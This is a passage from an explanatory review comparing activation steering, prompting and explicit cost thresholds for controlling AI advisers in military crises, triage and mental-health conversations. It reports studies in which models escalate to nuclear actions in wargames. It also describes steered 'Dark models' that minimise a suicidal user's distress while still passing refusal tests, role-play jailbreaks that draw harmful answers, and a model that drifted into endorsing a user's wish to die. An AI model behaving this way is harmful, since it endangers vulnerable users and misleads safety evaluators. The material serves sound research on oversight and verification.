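*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing escalation. The researchers built steering vectors for six emotions, including anger and fear, from people's descriptions of events that had made them feel those emotions. Their main results cover 23 models of up to four billion parameters, playing seven kinds of game. One is the dollar auction, a standard model of escalation in which bidders keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already bid. The researchers turned it into 3,261 scenarios, 983 of them drawn from matches of the strategy game Diplomacy.

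They used two measures. The first is how far steering moved each decision, as a share of the range of possible answers:

movement = average of |steered answer − unsteered answer| / range

The second also takes account of direction:

alignment = average of d × (steered answer − unsteered answer) / range

Here d is +1 if research on people suggests that the emotion should raise the answer in that game, −1 if it suggests that the emotion should lower it, and 0 otherwise. If anger should raise bids, and steering raises one bid by 40% of the range but lowers another by 40%, movement is 0.4 and alignment is 0.

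The results in the escalation game were close to that example. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, steering moved their decisions by 17% to 45% of the range, depending on the model. Yet alignment was within 0.02 of zero for 22 of the 23 models, so steering changed the decisions but didn't push them consistently in the direction that the human research predicts.

Lin and colleagues also steered with random vectors as a control. Averaged over all the games, the random vectors moved step-by-step decisions slightly further than the emotion vectors did in each of the 23 models. For the smallest Llama model, the movement was 0.401 with random vectors and 0.393 with emotion vectors. The emotion vectors did carry some meaning, since their average alignment reached about 0.07 in the best cases, while that of the random vectors stayed below 0.01. But a large change in a model's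 choices is not by itself evidence that a vector carries its intended meaning. Anyone who presents a restraint vector for use in a crisis should be able to show that it outperforms a random vector of the same size.

This evidence is limited, because an agency that wanted restraint would build a vector for restraint, not for fear or joy, and models this small may follow the scenarios poorly. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to help, however, since decisions moved further with it in 18 of the 23 models. Lin and colleagues suggest that a bias introduced early can build up more over a longer chain of reasoning, which would matter for any adviser that reasons at length before it answers.

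### Conversations with people in distress

The clearest demonstration that steering can change how a model treats a person in crisis comes from researchers who used it to make models behave harmfully. Chia and colleagues wanted to study how conversations with chatbots go wrong. Waiting for real examples would have been slow, so they used activation steering to build what they call "Dark models". They made vectors for eight harmful behaviours, such as minimising distress or treating a user's talk of a final departure as normal, and applied most of them at once to three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. To keep the text coherent, they first removed the parts of each vector that lay outside the model's usual range of activations.

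They then gave the models 20-turn conversations built from real mental-health messages, and another language model scored each reply from 1 to 5. For a suicidal user, a 3 means the reply shows some care but leaves out key safety steps, such as naming a crisis line. Under the stronger of two settings, the 14-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 4.6 to 1.8, and Llama-8B's fell from 4.1 to 2.3. The steered models still did well on a standard test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so someone who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

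Chia and colleagues' protections use prompts rather than steering. They generated candidate instructions, tested them on the Dark models and evolved the best ones over ten generations. They report results only for Llama-8B, on 60 conversations. The best prompt raised the average score from 2.43 to 2.88, while three generic safety prompts scored between 2.38 and 2.66. If the unsteered model would have scored about 4.1 on these conversations, as it did on the larger set, the best prompt reversed only about a quarter of the drop in score.

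The experiment gives proponents some encouragement, because the replies mostly matched the steering when it conflicted with the prompt. That is what one would expect if steering doesn't depend on the model following instructions. But the experiment steered a well-behaved model towards bad replies. It may be much harder to steer a poor adviser towards good ones, because there are many ways to fail a suicidal person and a good reply has to get several things right at once.

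### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to use steering to protect users. Developers train a model to play one character, the helpful assistant, but the model can also play many others, and the team suspected that some harmful behaviour occurs when it slips into one of them. Their remedy, activation capping, is a form of conditional steering that acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant character.

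The first step is to find the direction in a model's activations that separates the assistant from other characters. Lu and colleagues told each of three models to play 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost, and asked every role the same 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the answers in which it was fully in character. They also averaged its activations when it answered as its ordinary self. They then subtracted the average over all roles from this ordinary average and called the result the Assistant Axis.

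The second step is to decide which activations count as normal. An activation's position along the axis is a single number, called its projection. Lu and colleagues computed the projections for a large collection of answers, both ordinary and in character, and tried several cut-offs. The 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the answers fall below, gave the best compromise between safety and ability.

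The third step happens while the model runs. At each token, the software compares the projection with the cut-off. If the projection is at or above it, nothing changes. If it is lower, the software adds just enough of the axis to bring it up to the cut-off:

new activation = old activation + (cut-off − projection) × axis

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the cut-off is 2. An activation of (2, 2) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, so it stays as it is. An activation of (1, 1) has a projection of 1.4, which is 0.6 too low. Adding 0.6 times the axis gives (1.36, 1.48), whose projection is 2.

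Capping pushes harder the further the activation falls below a cut-off, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength to every request. In practice, capping may be less selective than it sounds, because the cut-off is close to the average for the model's ordinary answers. Many of those answers probably fall slightly below it and get a small push too.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A reduction of that size would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the answers harmful. They chose the layers and cut-off by comparing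 many settings on the same kinds of test, so performance on new attacks could be worse.

The study's most relevant finding for a helpline is that models can drift from the assistant end of the axis without being attacked. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away in conversations resembling therapy, partly in response to emotional disclosures. In one case, a simulated user told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. When the team replayed the same messages with capping, it recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. A crisis service would want that kind of correction, but the evidence comes from a handful of replayed conversations with simulated users,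 and Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best ones.

It is less clear that capping would make a military adviser more cautious. The assistant end of the axis is close to roles such as analyst, evaluator and consultant, so a capped model could still recommend a nuclear threat in the voice of a sober consultant. Capping might do more in games like Payne's, where the model plays a national leader and so may be further from the assistant end. Nobody seems to have tested this, although a test would need only an open-weight model and an existing wargame.

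### Larger models and other languages

According to a 2026 paper in *Science* on concept vectors, directions in activation space that each represent a concept, larger models respond better to steering. If that is true, it strengthens the case considerably, because the game experiments used no model above eight billion parameters and so understate what steering could do in a model that a government would want to use. Lin and colleagues did not find this pattern in the Qwen2.5 family, where average alignment fell from 0.061 to 0.038 to 0.021 as size rose from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. But these are all tiny models, and emotions may be unusually hard to steer. Capping did work in models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, which Lu and colleagues describe as well short of the frontier.

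The other claim is that vectors transfer across languages, so that one built from English examples would also work in, say, Korean. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) partly support this in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They extracted Qwen3-32B's Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages and measured each one's cosine similarity to the English axis, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web.

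Despite these differences, the English axis worked almost as well as each language's own axis. Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages while prompting it to play a harmful character. Strong steering towards the assistant lowered the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%, and the choice of axis made no significant difference at that strength. With weaker steering, the results for the two axes differed by about two percentage points.

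The cut-off used in capping transfers much less well to other languages. The model's ordinary state lay above the English cut-off only in English. In the other 30 languages it lay below, furthest in those with the least web text, so a cap set in English would alter the model's ordinary answers in all 30. Yoo and colleagues calculated this from the activations and didn't measure the effect on the replies, which might be harmless or even helpful. A helpline for Swahili speakers would be safer with a cut-off set from Swahili conversations, but good examples would be harder to collect. In the least-resourced languages, the model fully took on its assigned role in only 38% of answers, compared with 82% in the best-resourced ones.

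## The case for prompts and stated priorities instead

The opposing view is that people should control a crisis adviser with text and rules they can read and debate. A lawyer can check a sentence such as "recommend a threat only if the adversary has already moved forces" against the rules of engagement, and an investigator can later find out whether it was in the prompt at the time. But the model may not follow what it is told, so this view also needs evidence that written instructions work in something like a crisis. The best evidence so far comes from a wargame and from emergency medicine.

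### Adding instructions to a wargame

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the 14-day wargame of Rivera and colleagues, using only the scenario that starts without a conflict. They tested Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, which they expected to escalate readily. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

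Researchers tested three additions to a prompt of about 1,800 words, each under 50 words, and ran ten games with each. A summary of research on how adversaries misread each other lowered the average escalation score by 8%. Having the model first write private thoughts on how to balance its objectives against unwanted reactions lowered it by 28%. When the private thoughts had to be about de-escalation, the score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten games to none. Background knowledge seems to have helped less than having the model write about consequences before it acted.

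Elbaum and Panter also reduced the score by 48% by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01. Lowering the temperature would probably transfer less well than the prompts, because it only makes a model stick to its most likely answer. If that answer is a strike, the model will recommend strikes more often.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too narrow to support this. It comes from one small model in one scenario. Even with the de-escalation prompt, the nations' average score on the last day was 6.5, well above zero, compared with 11.1 without it. The game also didn't measure whether nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave up everything would have scored very well. Still, they tested the prompt in a full wargame, which no one has done with steering.

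### Stating what each error costs

An instruction to reduce risk doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to set that level. It starts from a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended emergency care in only 48% of the clear emergencies among a set of written medical cases. Either the underlying model couldn't recognise an emergency, or it could but recommended emergency care only when its confidence was very high.

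To tell these apart, Yamin and colleagues asked models, in separate conversations, how likely each patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. Their main analysis used 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. The models ranked patients well. For a randomly chosen emergency and non-emergency, the chance that a model gave the emergency the higher probability was between 95% and 99%.

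The models differed more in what they did with those probabilities. When given no stated priorities, the newer models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies but also sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Each model in effect made its own trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms, and a hospital that installed one would have adopted that trade-off without choosing it.

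Decision theory gives a rule for making the choice openly. Let *p* be the probability of an emergency, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Sending the patient to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, since it is a mistake only if there is no emergency. Not sending the patient has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Sending is therefore better when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

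which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sending a patient to hospital is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A patient with a 7% chance of an emergency goes to hospital under the first threshold but not the second. Two doctors who disagree about this patient may agree on the diagnosis and disagree only about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

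Yamin and colleagues then told the models, in ordinary language, how much worse one error was than the other, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. They used each model's decisions and probabilities to work out the ratio it had applied. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted when reasoning was off.

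GPT-5-mini is reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. With reasoning on and a stated ratio of five or ten, the model caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in false alarms. The comparison with ChatGPT Health is imperfect because Yamin and colleagues couldn't query the service or see its hidden instructions. The service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, so a badly chosen threshold explains only part of its failure.

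These were written cases, without a crowded waiting room or a patient whose condition changes. The rule would be even harder to apply in a military crisis. It assumes two options and a fixed amount of harm from each error, but putting forces on alert after a false warning might provoke the attack the alert was meant to guard against. The harm from a false alarm then depends on how the adversary reacts, which nobody knows in advance.

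### Checking a threshold and checking a strength

A reviewer can check a 5% threshold case by case. Every patient the model gave more than a 5% chance of needing emergency care should have a referral, and every exception is an error. The reviewer can also check the probabilities, since about one in twenty of the patients given a 5% chance should turn out to need emergency care. Most of the models did badly on this check, despite ranking patients well.

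A hospital can partly correct for this by choosing the threshold from cases its own doctors have reviewed. If a model consistently estimates 10% when the true risk is 5%, a hospital that wants to act at a true risk of 5% sets the threshold at 10%. Ordinary software can then compare the model's estimate with the threshold, so applying the rule doesn't depend on the model. As Yamin and colleagues point out, this adjustment works only while the relationship between estimated and actual risk stays stable. A new disease or a mass-casualty event could change that relationship.

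A steering strength of 3 has no meaning on its own, because it multiplies a vector whose length depends on how someone built it. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, reports that a trait first becomes more pronounced as the strength rises and then less so. An operator who raised the strength to make a model more restrained could therefore make it less restrained.

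Proponents of steering could use the triage method, which needs only a model's text, to give steering strength a meaning. They would steer a model, collect its decisions and probabilities, and calculate the cost ratio they imply. But that ratio would measure one model on one set of cases, whereas the 5% is the policy itself. Steering might also change the probabilities the model reports, which would make the ratio hard to interpret.

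### Comparisons of steering with prompting

In the best-known comparison, *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

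Prompting averaged 0.894 across both models, and the best fine-tuning method averaged 0.741. The best steering method, which Wu and colleagues designed and trained themselves, reached 0.543. Adding a difference of averages, the standard method described earlier, scored 0.239, and sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.165. Steering scored this low even though Wu and colleagues chose the best strength separately for every concept. Higher strengths made the answers less relevant to the request with every steering method they used.

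Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled sparse-autoencoder features more carefully and nearly matched one of the fine-tuning methods, though not prompting. They say the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers train models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable when comparing research methods, but someone choosing how to control a model that advises in crises has good reason to use that training.

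Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering pushes equally at every token. So they trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's changes, with a different strength for each token. Applied at every layer, it slightly outscored prompting on AxBench. But it learns from answers in which a prompt has already succeeded, so it is of little help to an agency that can't find a prompt that works.

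*DIAL* (2026) goes further in combining the two approaches. Its steering software reads a written instruction and takes a number, the adherence level, for how strongly to apply it. In training, the target at level α was

probability ∝ (probability without the instruction)^(1 − α) × (probability with it)^α

Level 1 matches ordinary prompting, and level 2 exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "wait" or "strike", and an instruction raises the probability of "wait" to 80%. At level 2, the target for "wait" is about 94%. If the instruction had made no difference, the target would stay at 50% at every level. This kind of steering can therefore amplify the effect of an instruction the model already follows, but it isn't trained to make the model follow an instruction it ignores.

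The table shows overall AxBench scores for Gemma-2-9B, with the 2025 methods steering at layer 20.

| Method | Source | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 |
| Best fine-tuning method | Wu and colleagues | 0.777 |
| Best steering method in 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 |
| Difference of averages | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 |
| Steering that imitates prompting | Heyman and Vandeputte | 1.120 |
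| Prompting, tested again | *DIAL* | 1.049 |
| Steering at adherence level 2 | *DIAL* | 1.059 |

On this benchmark, the best steering methods now perform about as well as prompting. They do worse when the instruction is precise. On instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a given format, steering with *DIAL*'s method alone was 11 to 26 percentage points less accurate than prompting on all six models tested, even at its best level. Heyman and Vandeputte's method didn't consistently beat prompting on such instructions either.

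*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on targets ranging from broad aims, such as showing enthusiasm, to specific ones, such as using the word "hooray". Steering matched or beat prompting on some of the broad aims. On the most specific ones, the best steering method scored 1.72 out of 4 on Gemma-2-9B and the difference of averages scored 0.07, while prompting stayed around 3. "Be more restrained" is a broad aim, so steering may suit it. Rules of engagement are much more specific, and they usually contain conditions, which none of these tests covered. The study also left out long contexts, multi-turn conversations and safety-critical subjects.

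### The reply from the steering side

Proponents of steering can accept these results but object that the instructions were tested under favourable conditions. In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, a program gave every nation a new prompt each day, so no instruction had to remain effective over a long conversation. In the triage study, the cost ratio came with a short description of a single patient. A real adviser might read hours of reports and messages after its instructions, and that text could weaken or override them. Heyman and Vandeputte add that a prompt which works consistently may be hard or impossible to write.

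Models can also fail to act on a prompt, as the weaker ones did in the triage study. Reasoning fixed this for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, but it takes time, which is scarce in a crisis. GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs with minimal reasoning, so the problem may matter most for small models, such as those a military unit runs on its own equipment.

An operator can repeat the instruction before every answer, which should help with dilution. A threshold applied by separate software can't be diluted, because it isn't part of the text the model reads. Neither measure corrects a false report, but a restraint vector doesn't either. If a false report misleads the model, the software will apply its threshold to an inaccurate probability.

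### A test that could decide between them

No published study appears to have compared steering with prompting on a crisis task. Triage would be a good first test because it has cases with agreed answers. The test would need an open-weight model capable enough to follow instructions about how bad each kind of error is. Researchers would give a prompt, a steering vector and an external threshold the same target, for example that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. They would tune all three on the same reviewed cases, fix the settings, and then try them on new cases. Some of these would be presented alone, some after a long conversation, and some alongside text arguing against referral.

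The score would be a weighted total of errors, with each miss counting as much as 19 false alarms. A method with 5 misses and 100 false alarms would score 5 × 19 + 100 = 195, which is better than the 240 for a method with 10 misses and 50 false alarms. If steering scored clearly lower after long or contrary text, and no higher otherwise, that would be a strong reason to use it even though nobody can read what it encodes. If a repeated prompt or an external threshold did as well as steering, there would be little reason to accept that opacity.

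For military advice, researchers could test a restraint vector and a random vector in Elbaum and Panter's wargame, which already uses an open-weight model. They would need to include the invasion and cyberattack scenarios that Elbaum and Panter left out, and to score both how far each nation escalated and whether it achieved its goals. They should also repeat the test on a larger model, because if steering works better on Mistral-7B, that might only show that small models are bad at following instructions.

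## The case for keeping model advice out of crisis decisions

Some people argue that no control available today, including steering, is good enough to justify relying on a model's advice in a crisis. They disagree with both the advocates of steering and the advocates of prompting, who differ on how to control a crisis adviser but assume that officials should consult one once it is under control.

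The argument is that experts don't agree on the right answers in a crisis, so nobody can say how often an adviser is right. The most important failures are rare and will probably happen in situations unlike the tests. If many officials consult one model, they may all make the same mistake at once. People short of time also tend to accept advice, so the official who is supposed to catch an error may miss it. These concerns would apply equally to a model that wasn't aggressive and had done well in every test so far.

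The argument is strongest for military crises, which lack the agreed answers that triage cases have. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* notes that military problems tend to be ambiguous, with little reliable data. It is also unclear whether tests reveal stable tendencies in models. Jensen and colleagues cite opinion-survey research in which models' answers became closer to random when researchers randomized the order of the options.

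Some of the researchers who supply evidence for this view do not go nearly that far themselves. In Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera and colleagues urge policymakers to be cautious about proposals to use language models in military and foreign-policy decisions. But their wargame tested agents acting without human oversight, and their strongest warning is about letting such agents make decisions, which is different from asking a model for options. Elbaum and Panter think it is too early to restrict the models, but they also write that speed and lack of emotion may be weaknesses in a crisis.

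### The verification objection

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, make the most far-reaching technical claim. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they write that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that end in catastrophic escalation.

Fujimoto and Benz compare verifying a model's tendency to escalate with verifying the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty prohibited the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, and independent experts could check the reading against an objective standard. Nobody has a comparable measurement for models. Fujimoto and Benz argue that research into what the internal parts of a network do is still too immature to produce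 evidence that all experts would accept.

If a steering vector lowers escalation in a set of tests, that is evidence about those tests, but an inspector still has nothing to measure that would establish whether it does so in other situations. Steering could even make verification harder, because an operator can set its strength to zero after the inspector leaves.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help develop verification tools and arms control. They recommend proceeding cautiously in the meantime, but don't call for a ban on model advice.

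One objection is that nobody can verify human advisers either. No inspection could establish that a general will never recommend a disastrous strike, and governments rely on generals anyway. The best answer is probably that different people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that three offices each assess a warning of attack, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together 0.1% of the time. If they all repeat the answer of one model that is also wrong 10% of the time, they are wrong together 10% of the time.

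In practice the difference would be smaller, because officials share training and sources, so their errors aren't independent, and because a model often answers differently when asked again, so three offices might not get the same mistake. There is also little direct evidence for this part of the argument. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a related danger, that failures could cascade through several models working together. Consulting models from different developers might help, but steering them all towards restraint might not, because they would all lean the same way even when the facts called for a forceful response.

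### Promises of human control

The usual reply is that a model only advises and a human makes the decision. Governments have made similar promises about nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over that decision. Stanford HAI also describes a bipartisan 2023 bill in Congress that would deny federal money to AI that launches nuclear weapons or selects their targets without meaningful human control.

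None of this prevents a model's advice from reaching a president. The 2022 review goes furthest by including the word "informing", but an officer who reads a model's summary and passes it on counts as a human in the loop. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to become more involved in selecting targets, assessing escalation and communicating during crises. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its command systems relies on AI to organize and analyze incoming information, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that including nuclear command and control is one of the strategy's priorities.

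Rules for conventional weapons have a similar gap. According to *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover systems that analyze intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. The Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, does address advice. It says states should train personnel to understand what these systems can and can't do, to reduce automation bias (relying too much on automated systems).

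Human control has sometimes depended on a person refusing to believe a machine. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer responsible for reporting launches, went against procedure and correctly declared a false alarm. But rejecting a machine's output can also lead to deaths. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*. Human control is therefore only as useful as people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

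### How people use the advice

The newest experiment on this, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who were hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an AI assistant showed the doctor possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, the researchers recorded the assistant's suggestions but hid them from the doctor. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

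The hidden condition is valuable because a misleading case can lead doctors and software to the same error. Without it, all of the 55.8% would have looked like deference, although over two-thirds of those matches would apparently have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points may be deference, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, found that military personnel deferred less to an AI system than to human intelligence officers. The experiment tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated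 the gap, according to Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

This shows that the participants trusted AI less than they trusted officers, but not that they caught its mistakes. Closing the gap in trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because details that make people more willing to approve a sound strike may also make them more willing to approve an unsound one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

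Kahn and colleagues measured how often people followed wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. In rounds where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group.

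These rates probably understate how often people gave in, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to switch to. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 1,592 rounds, about as many as we would expect without that filter. If 702 people each do five of the easier rounds and get AI advice in 45% of them, that makes about 1,580. The same problem would inflate the reported rate of rejecting correct advice, about 45% of rounds in both groups, because someone who was right from the start would count as rejecting it.

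The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues assigned right and wrong advice at random, so advice from an adviser described this way was no more likely to be correct, yet they regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. If an agency told its officers that an adviser had passed extensive tests and was steered towards restraint, they might likewise defer to it more, whether or not the steering worked.

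In Australian experiments, software that labelled objects on a screen had no significant effect on whether people chose to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit this finding to simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see for themselves (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*).

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study of mammograms, which produced the most alarming results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An official might similarly come to trust a crisis adviser that had handled months of routine incidents well. Experience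 gave the radiologists some protection, but few officials have any experience of a nuclear crisis.

The results vary widely, perhaps partly because people could check the advice more easily in some experiments than in others. In a crisis, an official often can't check it in time. None of these experiments put senior officials in a strategic crisis. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) comes nearest, with a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it was used for a non-lethal purpose, with some human control and international oversight. These stated attitudes may not predict what an officer would do with two minutes left to decide.

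### Options the human never sees

Even an official who questions every recommendation can only choose among the options the model presents. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which institutions that prize speed let AI narrow the choices before a commander knows there was a choice to make. In ordinary automation bias, the commander can at least see the alternatives. Steering a model towards restraint might add milder options, but it could also remove forceful ones that the official ought to consider, without the official knowing.

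Shereshevsky is more worried about speed and scale. In his illustration, a human-led process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could find 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If steering made the system withhold nine out of ten, it would still produce 1,825 a year. He and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't attack every lawful target, and that AI removes this limit. He presents the argument as theoretical, and concedes that states in a bitter urban war might cause as much destruction without such systems.

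### The team with the adviser and the team without it

The opposing case is that unaided people also make mistakes in crises, as the crew of the Vincennes did. An adviser that is sometimes wrong may still improve decisions, and if it does, keeping it out would lead to more deaths. In the Spanish study, the doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. That comparison was biased towards the assistant because the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), let both groups use conventional resources. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without one 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical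 AI*, while the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. A good adviser may therefore add little if people don't use it well.

What matters, then, is whether a team decides better with the adviser than without it. Let *u* be the share of decisions the team gets right unaided, *r* the share it gets right when the advice is right, *w* the share when the advice is wrong, and *q* how often the advice is right. With the adviser, the team gets a share of

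*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

right. This is better than *u* when

*q* > (*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

Suppose a team is right 70% of the time unaided, 90% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. The adviser must then be right more than 60% of the time to improve the team's accuracy. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the team's accuracy rises to 80%. If an unfamiliar crisis cuts the adviser's accuracy to 50%, the team's falls to 65%, which is worse than having no adviser. This calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, so an adviser could raise the team's average accuracy and still make a catastrophe more likely.

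The lack of agreed answers matters most here, because without them nobody can estimate *q* for a military crisis. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends continuous testing, an officer responsible for AI in each unit, and records of errors and harms. These measures are sensible for logistics or routine planning, where errors are frequent and survivable, but they help less with a decision that a government may face once in decades.

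A suicidal person alone with a chatbot has no team, so the fair comparison is between the chatbot and the help the person would otherwise get, which may be a trained counsellor or nothing.

### A trial of the whole team

A trial could measure most of this for military teams. Researchers would give small teams of serving officers and officials several crisis scenarios under a time limit. They would randomly assign each scenario to be handled with no model, an unsteered model, or the same model steered towards restraint at an operating point fixed in advance. All teams would have the same reports and reference material. When a team had no model, the model would still run unseen, as in the Spanish study, to show which errors teams would make even without its advice.

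The scenarios should include questions with known answers, such as whether a radar track is an airliner, even though the best response may be disputed. After a run of accurate advice, like the one that won over the radiologists, the researchers would plant errors in some of the model's assessments. Some teams would get the same text under a human staff officer's name, to separate deference to AI from deference to any confidently worded advice.

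The trial would mainly measure how often teams accepted a planted error, got the facts right and took an irreversible step. Judges who didn't know which teams had a model would rate the responses, and the researchers would publish both the ratings and the judges' disagreements. The trial would need about 130 decisions involving wrong advice in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 38.8% and 55.8%. It would need more in practice because decisions by the same team tend to be similar.

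Steering could affect the team in ways that testing the model alone would not show. A calmer memo might reduce reckless decisions, or it might make a wrong assessment easier to believe.

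## Whether steering works in situations it was not built on

An agency has to build a steering vector from examples of past or invented crises and hope that its effect carries over to the next one. Most published results give little indication of whether it would, because they are averages over inputs that closely resemble the examples used to build the vector.

### What an average hides

Suppose an agency tests a restraint vector on 30 scenarios. In each one, the unsteered model is equally likely to give restrained or escalatory advice, which is a score of 0 in the toy model from the first section. Steering adds 1.5 to the score in 20 scenarios and subtracts 1 in the other ten, so the average change is

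(20 × 1.5 − 10 × 1) / 30 ≈ +0.67

Steering raises the chance of restrained advice from 50% to 82% in 20 of the 30 scenarios but lowers it to 27% in the other ten. The overall average is 63%, so anyone who sees only that figure will think the vector works. How much the ten failures matter depends on what they have in common. If they have nothing in common, the agency might accept them in exchange for the 20 improvements. But if all ten involve a deadline, the vector makes the model more dangerous whenever time is short.

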